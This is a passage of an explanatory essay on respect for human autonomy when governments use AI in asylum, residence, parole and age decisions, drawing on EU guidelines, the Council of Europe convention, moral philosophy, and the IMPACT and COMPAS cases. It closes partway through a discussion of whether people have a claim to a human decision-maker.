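# Respect for human autonomy when governments use AI to decide people's legal status

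## What is the principle, and which government decisions does it concern?

Respect for human autonomy is a principle in the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Under this principle, those who build and use AI systems should protect people's autonomy, meaning their capacity to form their own values and reasons and to direct their lives by them. The principle is hard to apply in government, where officials use automated systems to help decide who is a refugee, who may stay in a country, who goes free and who counts as a child.

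### Status decisions

A person's legal status is their standing in law, such as refugee, resident, citizen, minor or detainee. A status decision is an official decision that grants, refuses, changes or withdraws such a standing. In asylum cases, the most familiar kind, an official hears a person's account of what they fear at home and decides whether it meets the legal definition of a refugee. A residence decision settles whether a foreigner may live in the country, and usually whether they may work there. Naturalisation turns a resident into a citizen. A judge or immigration officer who orders detention makes someone a detainee, and a parole board partly reverses such a change when it lets a prisoner serve the rest of a sentence outside prison. Recognition as a minor matters most to young people who arrive without parents or papers, because the authorities' decision can determine whether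 they live with carers and go to school or share a hostel with adult strangers.

Much more depends on these decisions than on most other government decisions about a person. Someone refused residence can lose a job, a tenancy, access to health care and the right to live in the same country as their family, because each depends on that status. Mistakes are also hard to undo. Someone the state has already removed from the country must appeal from abroad, if they can appeal at all, and a child whom officials wrongly record as an adult may have become an adult before the record is corrected.

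European data protection law treats such decisions as serious for much the same reason. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, has endorsed guidelines on *Automated decision-making and profiling*. Under those guidelines, an automated decision has a "legal effect", and so faces special restrictions, if it affects someone's legal rights, such as the freedom to vote or take legal action, or if it changes their "legal status" or their rights under a contract. The examples given are cancelling a contract, granting or denying child or housing benefit, refusing admission to a country, and denying citizenship. The guidelines don't define legal status, and their examples leave out asylum, detention and disputed age, though all three plainly fit.

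Every status decision involves an affected person, whose status is at issue, and an official, the public employee or judge to whom the law gives the decision. The law often leaves the official some discretion, meaning room to choose among lawful outcomes in light of the particular case, but the amount varies. Anyone who meets the definition of a refugee has a right to recognition, so an asylum official has little choice about the outcome but needs a great deal of judgment to work out whether the applicant's account is true. A parole board often has a real choice even when nobody disputes the facts. Automation can replace either the official's choice of outcome or the official's judgment about what happened.

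### What a system can do in a status decision

Software can enter a status decision in at least five ways, and each leaves the official with a different job.

A government may fully automate a decision, so that it takes effect without a person having considered the case. A program checks an application against government records and issues the permit or the refusal. People still write the rules or choose the data beforehand, and someone may hear an appeal afterwards. But whoever sets the thresholds exercises discretion once for everybody, so nobody exercises it in the individual case. Some designs automate only approvals and pass every doubtful application to an official, who then gets the cases that most need judgment.

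In the other four roles, the system is a decision-support tool, and an official still formally decides. A tool that recommends an outcome, such as refusal, release or detention, changes the official's task from answering a question to checking an answer. The official can adopt the recommendation or override it by deciding differently, but an official with a long queue can also approve it without checking.

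A score might place a prisoner in a high-risk band for reoffending, or send a visa application to a slower queue for closer checks, but an official still has to decide whether to release the prisoner or admit the applicant. The official must also work out what the score is evidence of, because a figure that describes people with similar records does not establish what this person will do. Sorting affects a case even before the official opens the file, because it can determine how much time and suspicion the case receives.

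Other tools summarise the evidence. A language model can cut a long asylum interview transcript to one page. The official still makes the entire legal judgment, but bases it on a record that the software selected. An official can easily check a sentence in the summary against the transcript, but omissions are much harder to catch because nothing in the summary points to them. An official who reads the full transcript to look for them saves no time.

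The last role for AI is to supply a fact, such as that a face matches a passport or that the person in a photograph is nineteen. The official then applies the law to that fact. The more the case depends on the fact, the less the official has left to decide. For a young person without papers, nearly the whole case depends on age, so once the file records an age of nineteen, there may be no legal question left to answer.

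The five roles therefore cannot be neatly ranked by influence. A recommendation that an official examines carefully may affect the decision less than an age estimate that nobody rechecks. Several roles can also combine in one case. An asylum claim might go through an identity match, a sorting tool and a summariser before an official reads any of it, and none of that software would have recommended anything.

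### Where the principle comes from

The best-known official statement of the principle is in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), published by the European Commission but written by an independent body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. Nathalie Smuha, the group's coordinator, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that its 52 members issued a draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 contributors and released the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines' four ethical principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these, the group derived seven more concrete requirements, the first being "human agency and oversight", and then a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

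Under the heading *Respect for human autonomy*, the experts wrote that people who interact with AI systems must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves" and be able to take part in the democratic process. Systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". They should add to people's cognitive, social and cultural skills, and the division of work between people and machines should leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice". In the experts' view, this means securing human oversight over the work processes in AI systems. They added that AI should support people in their jobs and aim to create meaningful work.

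The word "unjustifiably" is important when applying the prohibition to status decisions. A state that refuses someone residence and then removes them is coercing them, whether or not it uses AI, and most people accept that some coercion of this kind is legitimate. The passage contains no test for distinguishing justified coercion from unjustified coercion.

The European Commission lists three approaches to human oversight under the first requirement. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in each decision. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in. With a "human in command", people control whether and how the system is used. A ministry could satisfy the third, and arguably the second, without any official looking at a particular applicant's file.

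The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its first principle, in Article 7, concerns human dignity and individual autonomy. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes autonomy as the capacity for self-determination, which includes making choices without coercion and living freely. It adds that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", and that individuals should have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives. The negotiating states are unlikely to have meant this control literally, since it would give an asylum applicant a veto over the ministry's software.

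Even so, the treaty's drafters paid more attention to the affected person than the European Union's experts did. They named immigration, asylum procedures and border control among the uses of AI that states should consider when they assess risks. In a passage on democratic processes, they also tied Article 7 to agency (the capacity to form an opinion and act on it) and influence (the "capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf"). Someone waiting for a status decision has little control, but can still have influence in this sense if the official listens to what they put forward. The drafters were milder on human oversight, which they only encouraged states to provide.

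The European Union's 2024 AI Act takes the principle from the expert group. Recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, cites the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. Under one of these, human agency and oversight, AI should serve people as a tool, respect human dignity and personal autonomy, and stay under appropriate human control.

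### Whom these texts bind

Smuha notes that the 2019 guidelines are voluntary and that the group added practical tools partly so that signing up to them would not become an empty publicity exercise. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital rights organisation Access Now objected to relying on ethics in this way. It argued that a government or company can perhaps write off the breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights must be respected in all circumstances. The objection has particular force for status decisions, because an applicant who loses needs grounds to plead in court, and a voluntary guideline provides only weak ones.

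A recital is only a little stronger. It can help a court interpret the articles that follow, but it creates no duty of its own. The AI Act's binding rules on human oversight are in its articles.

The convention creates legal obligations only for states that have ratified it, and only once it is in force. The European Commission (2025), in its proposal that the European Union conclude the treaty, lists the Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and eight other countries as signatories on 5 September 2024. Signature alone does not commit a state to carry out a treaty. Even states that ratify it keep considerable discretion. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters deliberately kept the principles very general and meant to create no new human rights, and a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, a ground that governments may well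 invoke at a border. The clause on autonomy may have most of its effect indirectly. The legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards, which already bind states.

### Users and applicants

The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote its principle largely with the users of AI in mind, partly because it took the principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) from a project that had adapted them from medical ethics. In medical ethics, autonomy is closely tied to a patient's consent to treatment, so the group named informed consent as the value that puts autonomy into practice. It also wrote that autonomy gives "a consumer or user" of an AI system the right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to know about it, to opt out and to withdraw.

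The final 2019 passage has no such list and refers more broadly to "humans interacting with AI systems". But the requirement that implements it, which PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces, still opens with the aim of supporting "the user's agency".

An asylum applicant is not a user in this sense, because the applicant did not choose the system and may never interact with it. An official might, for instance, run the interview transcript through a summariser a week later. Of the four rights in the draft, only the right to know carries over easily, because the others assume that a person can go elsewhere. No other ministry in the country grants asylum, and an applicant who withdraws from the process gives up the claim. In a separate passage on dealings with the state, the High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed that governments inform citizens about automated treatment of their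 data and let them opt out, but most people who seek asylum or residence are not citizens. The Expert Group mentions immigrants under a different principle, the avoidance of harm, as one of several vulnerable groups.

The user in a status decision is the official. According to a footnote in the draft, rules on AI at work might protect anyone who uses it in their job, so that they keep their own decision-making capabilities and the system does not constrain them. That would safeguard the official's autonomy, but the decision affects the applicant's life. An official who is free to disregard a system can do so as easily out of prejudice as out of care, and one who follows it faithfully may pass on its errors or may spare the applicant a worse decision. Preserving the official's judgment helps the applicant only if the official uses it on the applicant's case, and the principle as the experts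 worded it does not guarantee that.

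## What does respect for autonomy require of a state that decides a person's status?

An official can study a person's file carefully and still wrong them, for instance by applying a rule that nobody could justify to them. What people can claim from the state on grounds of autonomy depends on what autonomy is, and philosophers disagree about whether it is entirely a matter of a person's psychology or also of their circumstances.

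### Autonomy in the mind and in the world

In *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) build their account of autonomy from two rival theories. John Christman's theory is psychological. He holds that autonomous people are competent, meaning they can reflect on their values and act on them. Their values are also authentic, meaning they would not feel alienated from them after thinking hard about how they came to hold them. Marina Oshana objects that someone can meet both conditions and still not run their own life. Her example is a wife who, after reflection, gladly defers to her husband. She has no say over money and has never acquired the skills she would need to leave. Oshana denies that this woman is autonomous, even if she is content, because she has no real power over how she lives.

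Rubel and colleagues combine parts of competing accounts of autonomy. They keep competence and add Oshana's social conditions that let people act on their values, such as security against other people's arbitrary power, some financial independence and control over the main parts of life. They treat authenticity as evidence. If people would disown their values on reflection, something in their circumstances has probably gone wrong, but that alone does not settle whether they are autonomous.

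The social conditions for autonomy matter a great deal when the state is the powerful party. Between 2004 and 2012, New York police made more than 4.4 million short street stops. About 12 per cent led to an arrest or a summons, and 98.5 per cent of the frisks found no weapon. More than four in five of the people stopped were Black or Hispanic. Each stop took a few minutes, but Rubel and colleagues argue that residents lost autonomy by living with the prospect of another stop at the whim of the police. A foreigner whose permit an official can withdraw at will is in a similar position, even if the official never does. The risk of losing the permit gives them reason not to join a protest or report a bad landlord.

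Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy differently, into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are their own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that the person can act on them and has meaningful options. A refusal of status mainly damages agency, because the applicant still wants the same life but can no longer lead it. Damage to authenticity is slower and harder to see. Prunkl warns of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to fit the options available. A migrant who hears that a scoring tool penalises gaps in employment may give up the idea of studying and, after some years, forget having wanted to.

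Whether someone deserves respect should not depend on either account, because a state could then stunt people's autonomy and use the result as a reason to ignore them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, therefore base the duty of respect on people's capacities, including undeveloped ones. They add that someone whose capacity is limited by age or disability has a right to take part in governing their own life. A young person whose age the authorities dispute has at least that right, whether they are found to be a child or an adult.

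### Enough lives to choose from

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that choosing does little for autonomy unless the options are adequate. He imagined a man stuck for life in a pit, who can decide when to eat and sleep, and a woman on an island with a fierce animal, who needs all her wits to stay alive. The man has only trivial options, while the woman's are momentous but all about survival, so she can't pursue anything else she values.

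Refusing someone a residence permit can produce both shortages, because so much else in a person's life depends on having one. The choices that remain may be small, such as which week to leave. Someone who stays without permission is closer to the woman on the island, because seeing a doctor or reporting a theft may risk detection. A refugee whom the state sends home can face physical danger, as she does.

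This claim has a limit. Laitinen and Sahlgren write that autonomy requires a sufficient range of options, and that beyond some point extra options add nothing to the possibility of autonomous choice. A software engineer from a rich country who is refused a visa for another rich country still has many good options. Someone who has lived in a country for twenty years has less to fall back on, even if their country of nationality is safe, because they have built their working life and friendships where they live now.

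### A say in the decision

The claim to options concerns what a person can do after a decision, not how the state reached it. A ministry that gave out permits by lottery might leave most applicants with good options while ignoring everything they said. They could still complain that it had treated them as items to allocate.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that governing people by rules presupposes that they are responsible agents, able to understand a rule, follow it and answer for breaking it. A government abandons that view of people when it keeps its rules secret, changes them retroactively, demands the impossible or lets officials ignore the published ones. A migrant can plan around a residence rule that requires five years of lawful work, but not around a score based on undisclosed factors.

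Planning matters less to an asylum applicant, because the definition of a refugee is not an instruction that people could choose to follow. But Fuller also argued, in an essay on adjudication, that courts differ from other decision-makers in that the affected party takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument. An asylum applicant has an obvious interest in being able to do so.

British judges have developed a similar idea. The UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013) concerned three prisoners who argued that the board owed them an oral hearing. One of them, Osborn, had left prison on licence and then been recalled (Lord Reed, 2013, in *Booth v Parole Board*, the same judgment under another prisoner's name). The court unanimously allowed all three appeals (Cambridge Faculty of Law, 2013).

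*The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, on the blog Administrative Law Matters, recounts that Lord Reed held that fair procedures respect the dignity of the person concerned, who is likely to feel a "sense of injustice" without a say. He cited research showing that prisoners consider it important to contribute to the assessment of their own risk. He also agreed that fair procedures tend to improve decisions, because they bring out relevant information and test it. Judges in the lower courts had argued that this was the purpose of fair procedure, which implies that nothing is lost by omitting a hearing that would not change the result. According to a 2013 summary on the UKSC Blog, the board might need to hold an oral hearing when, for example, important facts are in dispute, it cannot properly assess the risk otherwise, or a prisoner can put their views across effectively only face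 to face.

In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Lord Sales (2025) takes from the case the idea that human beings regard themselves as responsible agents, who should have an opportunity to participate in decisions about them. This is a stronger basis than the sense of injustice, because people can be satisfied with a sham hearing or angry after a fair one. It also explains why a risk score can be a problem even when there is a hearing. If the board has settled on the score beforehand and nothing the prisoner says could change the weight it is given, the prisoner is not participating in the decision. The ruling concerned prisoners, so it does not by itself entitle a visa applicant to an interview. The argument so far also does not show that the listener must be human, which is a separate question.

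### Rules that a person could endorse

Someone can receive a full hearing and still lose under an indefensible rule, such as one that refuses residence to everybody born on a Tuesday. People therefore also have a claim to be subject only to rules that the state can justify to them. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, draw on Immanuel Kant, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon to argue for this claim.

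Christine Korsgaard, in the tradition of Kant, argues that each of us treats our own ability to decide what matters as a source of value. We value the ability itself, not the fact that it is ours, so consistency requires us to value it in everyone. Kant's humanity formula turns this into a rule against using a person merely as a means. Derek Parfit gave a more definite version of the rule, that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent.

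That protects each person's point of view, but other people's interests matter too. Under Kant's formula of universal law, we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. Parfit found in it a version of the golden rule, under which we should treat people only in ways we could accept if we had to occupy all of their positions. So autonomy supports a claim only to the extent that the claim is compatible with the reasonable interests of others.

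Rawls explained why people might accept such limits. He imagined them choosing the basic structure of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. They are rational, because they have aims and can reason about how to reach them. They are also reasonable, which for Rawls means that they will keep to fair terms of cooperation if others do. Since they could end up in any position, they would accept rules that restrain everyone. A rule can therefore limit someone's autonomy and still respect it, as long as the rule is part of fair terms of cooperation.

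Scanlon's theory concerns how people treat each other rather than the structure of society. On his account, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as the basis of a free and informed agreement. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on comparing burdens. Rejecting an arrangement is unreasonable if the objector's burden is lighter than other people's, the arrangement brings substantial benefits, and the alternatives would be at least as hard on others and not much better overall. The comparison is between individuals, so small conveniences to many people do not simply add up to outweigh one person's grave complaint.

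Rubel and colleagues use these ideas to form the Reasonable Endorsement Test. Under this test, an action can be morally permissible only if principles "that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse" would allow it. Passing the test is not enough to make an action permissible. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it is a fair term of cooperation, so an applicant may have reason to accept a rule that disadvantages them. Rubel and colleagues present the test as a first approximation of what several theories share, and they do not claim to have proved it.

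### The teachers and the defendant

Their first application is to schoolteachers. Washington, DC, adopted a scoring tool called IMPACT to identify and remove ineffective teachers, and fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent in 2010 and 5 per cent in 2011. A large part of the score came from a value-added model, which estimated statistically how much a teacher had contributed to pupils' annual test results. Rubel and colleagues argue that teachers could not reasonably endorse the tool, even though firing a bad teacher can be justified and the tool's errors may have affected everyone equally.

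One reason is reliability. The American Statistical Association reported that teachers account for 1 to 14 per cent of the variability in test scores, and that rankings built on value-added models are unstable. One teacher, Alyson Perschke, did so well when evaluators watched her teach that they asked to film her as an example to others, but her value-added score that year lowered her overall rating to average.

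A second reason is that teachers are not responsible for everything that affects their pupils' scores. In the city's poorest ward, 88 per cent of pupils came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the richest. Teachers do not cause the hunger or illness that holds pupils back. Rubel and colleagues also include things that teachers could do but should not be expected to do, such as repairing the classroom's air conditioning, which might raise scores.

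The stakes matter too. Teachers might welcome the same unreliable score as private feedback, but here it could end a career. The last factor is relative burden, which Rubel and colleagues added to the three in their earlier article. Minority teachers tended to work in the poorest wards, so the tool probably burdened them most. An uneven burden counts against a system if it is arbitrary, reflects an unjustifiable distinction, or adds to a group's existing disadvantage.

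Their other main case is Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin charged over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report contained scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report carried a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be. The prosecution urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge referred to them when imposing a sentence in the maximum range.

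In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) argue that the court wronged Loomis, though they accept that the COMPAS scores may not have left him worse off. He had a criminal record and had admitted serious conduct, so he might have received the same sentence without the scores. He is also white, and the racial bias that critics allege in COMPAS works against Black defendants. They cite the tool's accuracy, which researchers linked to Northpointe put at about 68 per cent, and the severity of prison, the harshest punishment Wisconsin has. They also object that the COMPAS questionnaire asked about things no defendant controls, such as whether his parents had separated and whether one of them had been in jail. This last objection is weaker than it looks, since judges without software also weigh facts that a defendant did not choose. Rubel and colleagues allow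 for this, and say only that a system becomes harder to endorse as such factors multiply.

Relative burden raises a different difficulty. The news outlet ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both claims can be true, as Rubel and colleagues show with an invented tool and 450 defendants, 300 of them Black and 150 white. The tool rates 200 Black and 50 white defendants as high risk. In both racial groups, four in five of those rated high risk reoffend, as do one in five of those rated low risk. Yet 40 of the 300 Black defendants (13 per cent) are rated high risk but do not reoffend, compared with 10 of the 150 white defendants (just under 7 per cent). The gap is wider among defendants who do not reoffend, where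 a third of Black defendants and a ninth of white defendants were rated high risk.

Rubel and colleagues then imagine a second tool that mislabels everyone at the higher rate, in a place where the police do not discriminate. They find it less objectionable, although it is worse for white defendants and no better for Black ones. But the two cases differ in how the police behave as well as in how errors are distributed, so police discrimination, rather than the uneven errors, may be what makes the original case wrong. The comparison still shows why a defendant might refuse to endorse a tool that predicts arrests accurately.

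Loomis complained mainly of secrecy. He argued that he could neither refute nor explain his COMPAS score because Northpointe kept the tool's workings to itself. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a published guide described the inputs, most of which were either fixed facts, such as his criminal history, or his own answers to questions. The court also required future reports to carry warnings about the tool's limits. Under this ruling, a defendant can check the inputs without learning how they produced the score. Rubel and colleagues argue that Loomis needed to know more in order to decide what to do, such as whether to appeal and on what grounds, which they call practical agency. They argue that he also needed to know more to understand what was happening to him, even if he could do nothing about it, which they call cognitive agency.

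### One refusal, three variations

Suppose Leila, a hotel cook, has lived in a country for eight years on temporary permits and applies for permanent residence. A decision-support tool flags her employment records as probably false, and an official refuses her application on that basis.

Leila's case depends first on how often the tool is wrong about people like her, which its overall accuracy can hide. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 applicants submit false records, and the tool catches 36 of them but also flags 48 of the 960 honest applicants. It is right about roughly 95 per cent of all applicants, yet more than half of those it flags are honest. Leila could reasonably endorse a rule under which a flag prompts an official to ask for her payslips, but not one under which the flag alone decides her case. Her objection to the tool's errors would be much weaker if it almost never flagged an honest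 applicant.

Now suppose the tool is reliable in the narrower sense that the gap it finds in her tax record is real. If she worked for cash and declared nothing, she can hardly complain that the ministry holds the gap against her. But if the hotel filed its payroll late, the tool is right about the gap, yet the official has refused her for someone else's failing. She could perhaps have chased the hotel's accountant every month, but she can say, like the teacher with the broken air conditioner, that this was too much to ask.

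The responsibility factor needs to be applied carefully outside cases like hers. Immigration rules often depend on things nobody controls, such as a spouse's nationality or a shortage of cooks, and refugee status depends on the conduct of a persecutor. Rubel and colleagues accept that people can endorse some rules of this kind, such as one under which teachers lose their jobs because the population has fallen. The objection is strongest when a decision treats a circumstance as the applicant's misconduct.

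In the last variation, the tool is accurate, the gap is Leila's own doing, and the letter says only that she has not met the credibility requirement. She doesn't know what the state thinks she has done, so she cannot tell whether to correct a record, appeal or apply again in two years. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) treat secrecy separately from the four factors. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, they argue that access to information is integral to respecting autonomy. A ministry could justify withholding the tool's exact weights on the grounds that disclosure would teach dishonest applicants what to hide. That would not justify withholding which months are missing from Leila's tax record, because she needs to know this to answer the case against her.

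### Whose duty it is

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that only moral agents can respect or disrespect someone, because only they can have duties, and that present AI systems are not moral agents. On this view, the tool in Leila's story could not have treated her with contempt. But a system can still fail to be as it should be. A clock ought to show the right time, although it has no duty to do so and deserves no blame when it stops. Laitinen and Sahlgren call this an "ought-to-be" norm and contrast it with the "ought-to-do" norms that bind people.

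Laitinen and Sahlgren work out what an AI system ought to be like by asking what a moral agent in its place would owe the person it affects. A human clerk who vetted Leila's records would have a duty not to mislead the official about them, so a vetting tool ought to be one that doesn't mislead the official either. The corresponding duties fall on people, just as a clockmaker should make clocks that work and a seller should warn buyers about unreliable ones. For AI systems, Laitinen and Sahlgren name engineers, sellers, users, maintenance staff and legislators.

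In a status decision, this means that a ministry cannot answer a complaint by blaming the software. But because so many people share the duties, each can blame another. The engineer can say that the system met the specification, the buyer that they relied on the engineer, and the official that they relied on both. Laitinen and Sahlgren's norms can establish that the system is defective without establishing who must repair it. For Leila, the most practical answer is that the state owes her the whole duty, since it chose the tool and has the power to refuse her. The state may then recover what it can from the supplier.

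Some writers hold the stronger view that any judgment based on group statistics denies a person's individuality, which would rule out such tools, but Laitinen and Sahlgren disagree. They argue that generalising is unavoidable and is compatible with treating people as individuals, as long as the information used captures the morally relevant facts about them in enough detail. An experienced official who distrusts a certain kind of payslip is also generalising. In discussing recommender systems, Laitinen and Sahlgren concede that predictions from past data can miss something important, because people who direct their own lives sometimes change them. A prisoner who has reformed, or a migrant who has left an exploitative employer, needs a way to show the change.

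### Objections and replies

Rubel and colleagues admit that their project will probably not persuade readers who doubt that autonomy matters morally. Such readers may not need it. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can condemn the use of an unreliable tool in a high-stakes decision because it does harm, without appealing to endorsement. The four factors seem enough to explain what is wrong. The theory of endorsement also faces a logical objection. If a tyrant were going to torture everyone as soon as all of humanity agreed on a moral principle, nobody could sensibly endorse a shared principle. Hugging a friend would still be permissible, so endorsement cannot be what makes an act right.

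The tyrant example shows that the test is a poor definition of morality, but not that it is a poor guide to decisions about residence permits, where agreement carries no such penalty. The overlap with consequentialism also means that a ministry can fix a bad tool without first settling which moral theory is right. The theories differ when a wrong leaves the outcome unchanged. If Loomis would have received the same sentence anyway, a consequentialist must look for harm elsewhere, perhaps in the errors that secrecy lets through in other people's cases, while a defender of autonomy can say that the court wronged Loomis himself. In *Osborn*, Lord Reed likewise treated taking part as valuable in itself, and a prisoner can rely on his ruling without having to argue from Kant. As Sales puts it, legal principles turn broad values into standards that courts can apply.

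Other critics think fairness explains these cases better. Rubel and colleagues answer that fairness is usually the conclusion of an argument. If everyone subject to a system could reasonably endorse it, it is fair, so listing fairness among the reasons for endorsement would be circular. The formal definitions of fairness do not help much, because they conflict. ProPublica and Northpointe used different definitions, and a tool generally cannot satisfy both when the underlying rates differ between groups. Choosing one definition over the other requires a reason other than fairness.

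Accuracy explains a good deal, but it cannot explain what is wrong with refusing Leila because her employer filed late, or with keeping correct grounds from her. Dignity is a more serious rival explanation. Lord Reed used the word, and Laitinen and Sahlgren regard autonomy as only one part of it. In many cases dignity and autonomy lead to the same result, and it matters little which term we use. The difference matters for people who cannot yet, or can no longer, direct their lives. A state owes decent treatment to a newborn whose nationality it decides, or to a person with advanced dementia whom it removes from the country. Autonomy is at best part of the reason, since the duty can hardly come from having to hear their account of themselves.

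The last objection is that states may rightly refuse people what they want. The Reasonable Endorsement Test allows a refusal if applicants could endorse the principle behind it, even if they don't welcome the refusal itself. Someone who forges a work history can recognise that a rule against forgery is a fair term of cooperation, and autonomy doesn't entitle anyone to an exemption.

A cap on numbers is harder to defend in this way. It burdens people outside the country and benefits those inside, and the fair terms of cooperation seem to belong to a society that the applicant has not joined. The test's wording covers each person subject to the action, which plainly includes someone whom the police put on an aeroplane. A state might still conclude that the test does not cover foreigners, because Rawls worked out his theory for a closed society, which people enter by birth and leave by death,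 and Rubel and colleagues apply their test to teachers and defendants, who are already members of a society. If applicants do count, the state must weigh each applicant's burdens against those of its residents. A cap might then be acceptable to people with good lives open to them elsewhere, but it would be much harder to justify to someone like Leila after eight years, and harder still to a refugee facing persecution. The test does not determine how many people a country should admit, so two governments could both pass it with very different numbers. Each would still have to choose whom to refuse on grounds that those people could check and answer.

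## Does a person have a claim to be judged by a human being?

A machine could in principle give Leila, the hotel cook, everything she needed to check and answer the case against her. It could list the months missing from her tax record, read the payslips she sent in reply, and apply a rule she had reason to accept. Even if it then correctly refused her, some philosophers and lawyers would say the state had wronged her, because no human being had judged her case.

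People have a part in every automated decision. As Huq (2020) notes in *A Right to a Human Decision*, designers choose the type of model and the training data, and staff keep the system running afterwards. If any human contribution were enough, every program would satisfy a claim to be judged by a human being. Huq therefore takes the claim to require that a human being judge a person's case after the system has classified that person. European data protection law already contains a limited right of this kind, but that does not settle whether people have a moral claim to it.

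### Circumstances that no rule foresaw

Suppose a country refuses permanent residence to anyone who has spent more than six months abroad. One applicant was away for seven because she gave her brother a kidney and then fell ill in hospital. The people who wrote the rule wanted to exclude applicants who had moved away, and they probably never thought of someone like her.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, uses "individual justice" for the idea that each case needs assessing on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. The argument for a human judge is roughly that justice includes this kind of attention, and software cannot supply it because it applies either rules written in advance or patterns from earlier cases. A person can look at the kidney donor's case and see that the rule gives the wrong result. On this view, only human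 judgment can give her individual justice, so she misses out on it if software alone decides, even if the software lets her stay.

The weakest premise is the sharp contrast between people and software, since officials also generalise from past cases. If a decision-maker only needs to be open to reasons nobody anticipated, some software may qualify. Binns published the article before language models came into wide use. A current model can read the donor's letter and explain why her absence does not defeat the purpose of the rule, but it has no authority to make an exception. A state could grant it that authority, but would then have to say who is responsible for the exceptions, which is a separate question from whether her case received attention.

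Binns also warns that, in practice, individual justice can conflict with consistency and people may get unequal amounts of it. In a seminar, *Human judgements in AI loops*, Binns (2020) questioned the common plan in which algorithms find the general patterns while human reviewers deal with the awkward cases. If a ministry used a score to pick out a tenth of its applications for human review, everyone else would get no human review, including people whose unusual circumstances the score had missed.

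Another approach is to ask how carefully a rule allows for exceptions, whether a person or an AI applies it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three factors: how far the rule is tailored to individuals, how uncertain its results are, and how much harm it could do. By that standard, a rough rule might be acceptable for issuing library cards but not for deporting people. The kidney donor could object to the six-month rule on these grounds without showing that only a human could have spotted the problem.

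### Judges who could change places with the judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judges that would still hold if machines made better decisions. They argue from democratic equality that people who make decisions in a democracy should be exposed to the effects of such decisions, so that the judge and the judged could in principle swap roles. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that another jury could one day try her. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, because until then a machine could not swap roles with the people it judges, however accurate its verdicts were.

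Their main example is the criminal jury, and the argument transfers badly to immigration. It assumes that human decision-makers could actually change places with the people they judge. A member of a parole board could conceivably go to prison, but an immigration judge who is a citizen can't seek asylum in her own country and normally can't be deported from it. If changing places has to be a real possibility, neither she nor a machine qualifies. Perhaps it is enough for her to recognise that she might have been born somewhere else, but that is closer to sympathy than to self-government, and the asylum applicant has no vote in the country anyway.

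In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) questions whether reversibility matters in itself. On this view, reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end could be restraint, since a judge who may one day stand trial has a reason not to be cruel. An AI judge has no career or enemies, so it may not need that particular restraint.

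In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that mercy is an end machines cannot serve, even in principle. They think a humane legal system needs mercy, and that role-reversibility makes it easier. Huq had already objected that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. Both points can be true, because people can have a claim to ask for mercy and have someone consider the request without having a claim to receive it. This matters in practice where a minister can let someone stay on compassionate grounds. It supports a human decision for people who ask for mercy after the ordinary rules have gone against them, but not for everyone.

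### Someone to answer for the decision

The philosopher John Tasioulas defends human judgment by appealing to reciprocity between the person who decides a case and the person it concerns. His argument can be reconstructed as follows. Anyone who exercises serious power over another person should be able to give reasons, listen to the reply and take responsibility for the result. Only someone who can be held to account, and who knows what it is like to be subject to such power, can do that. Machines cannot, so someone refused by a machine has nobody to hold responsible.

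Sales explains that English public law developed by controlling individual officials, without treating the state as a legal actor. Those officials had to explain their decisions to the courts. When a court reviews an automated refusal, it may find no official whose reasoning it can examine.

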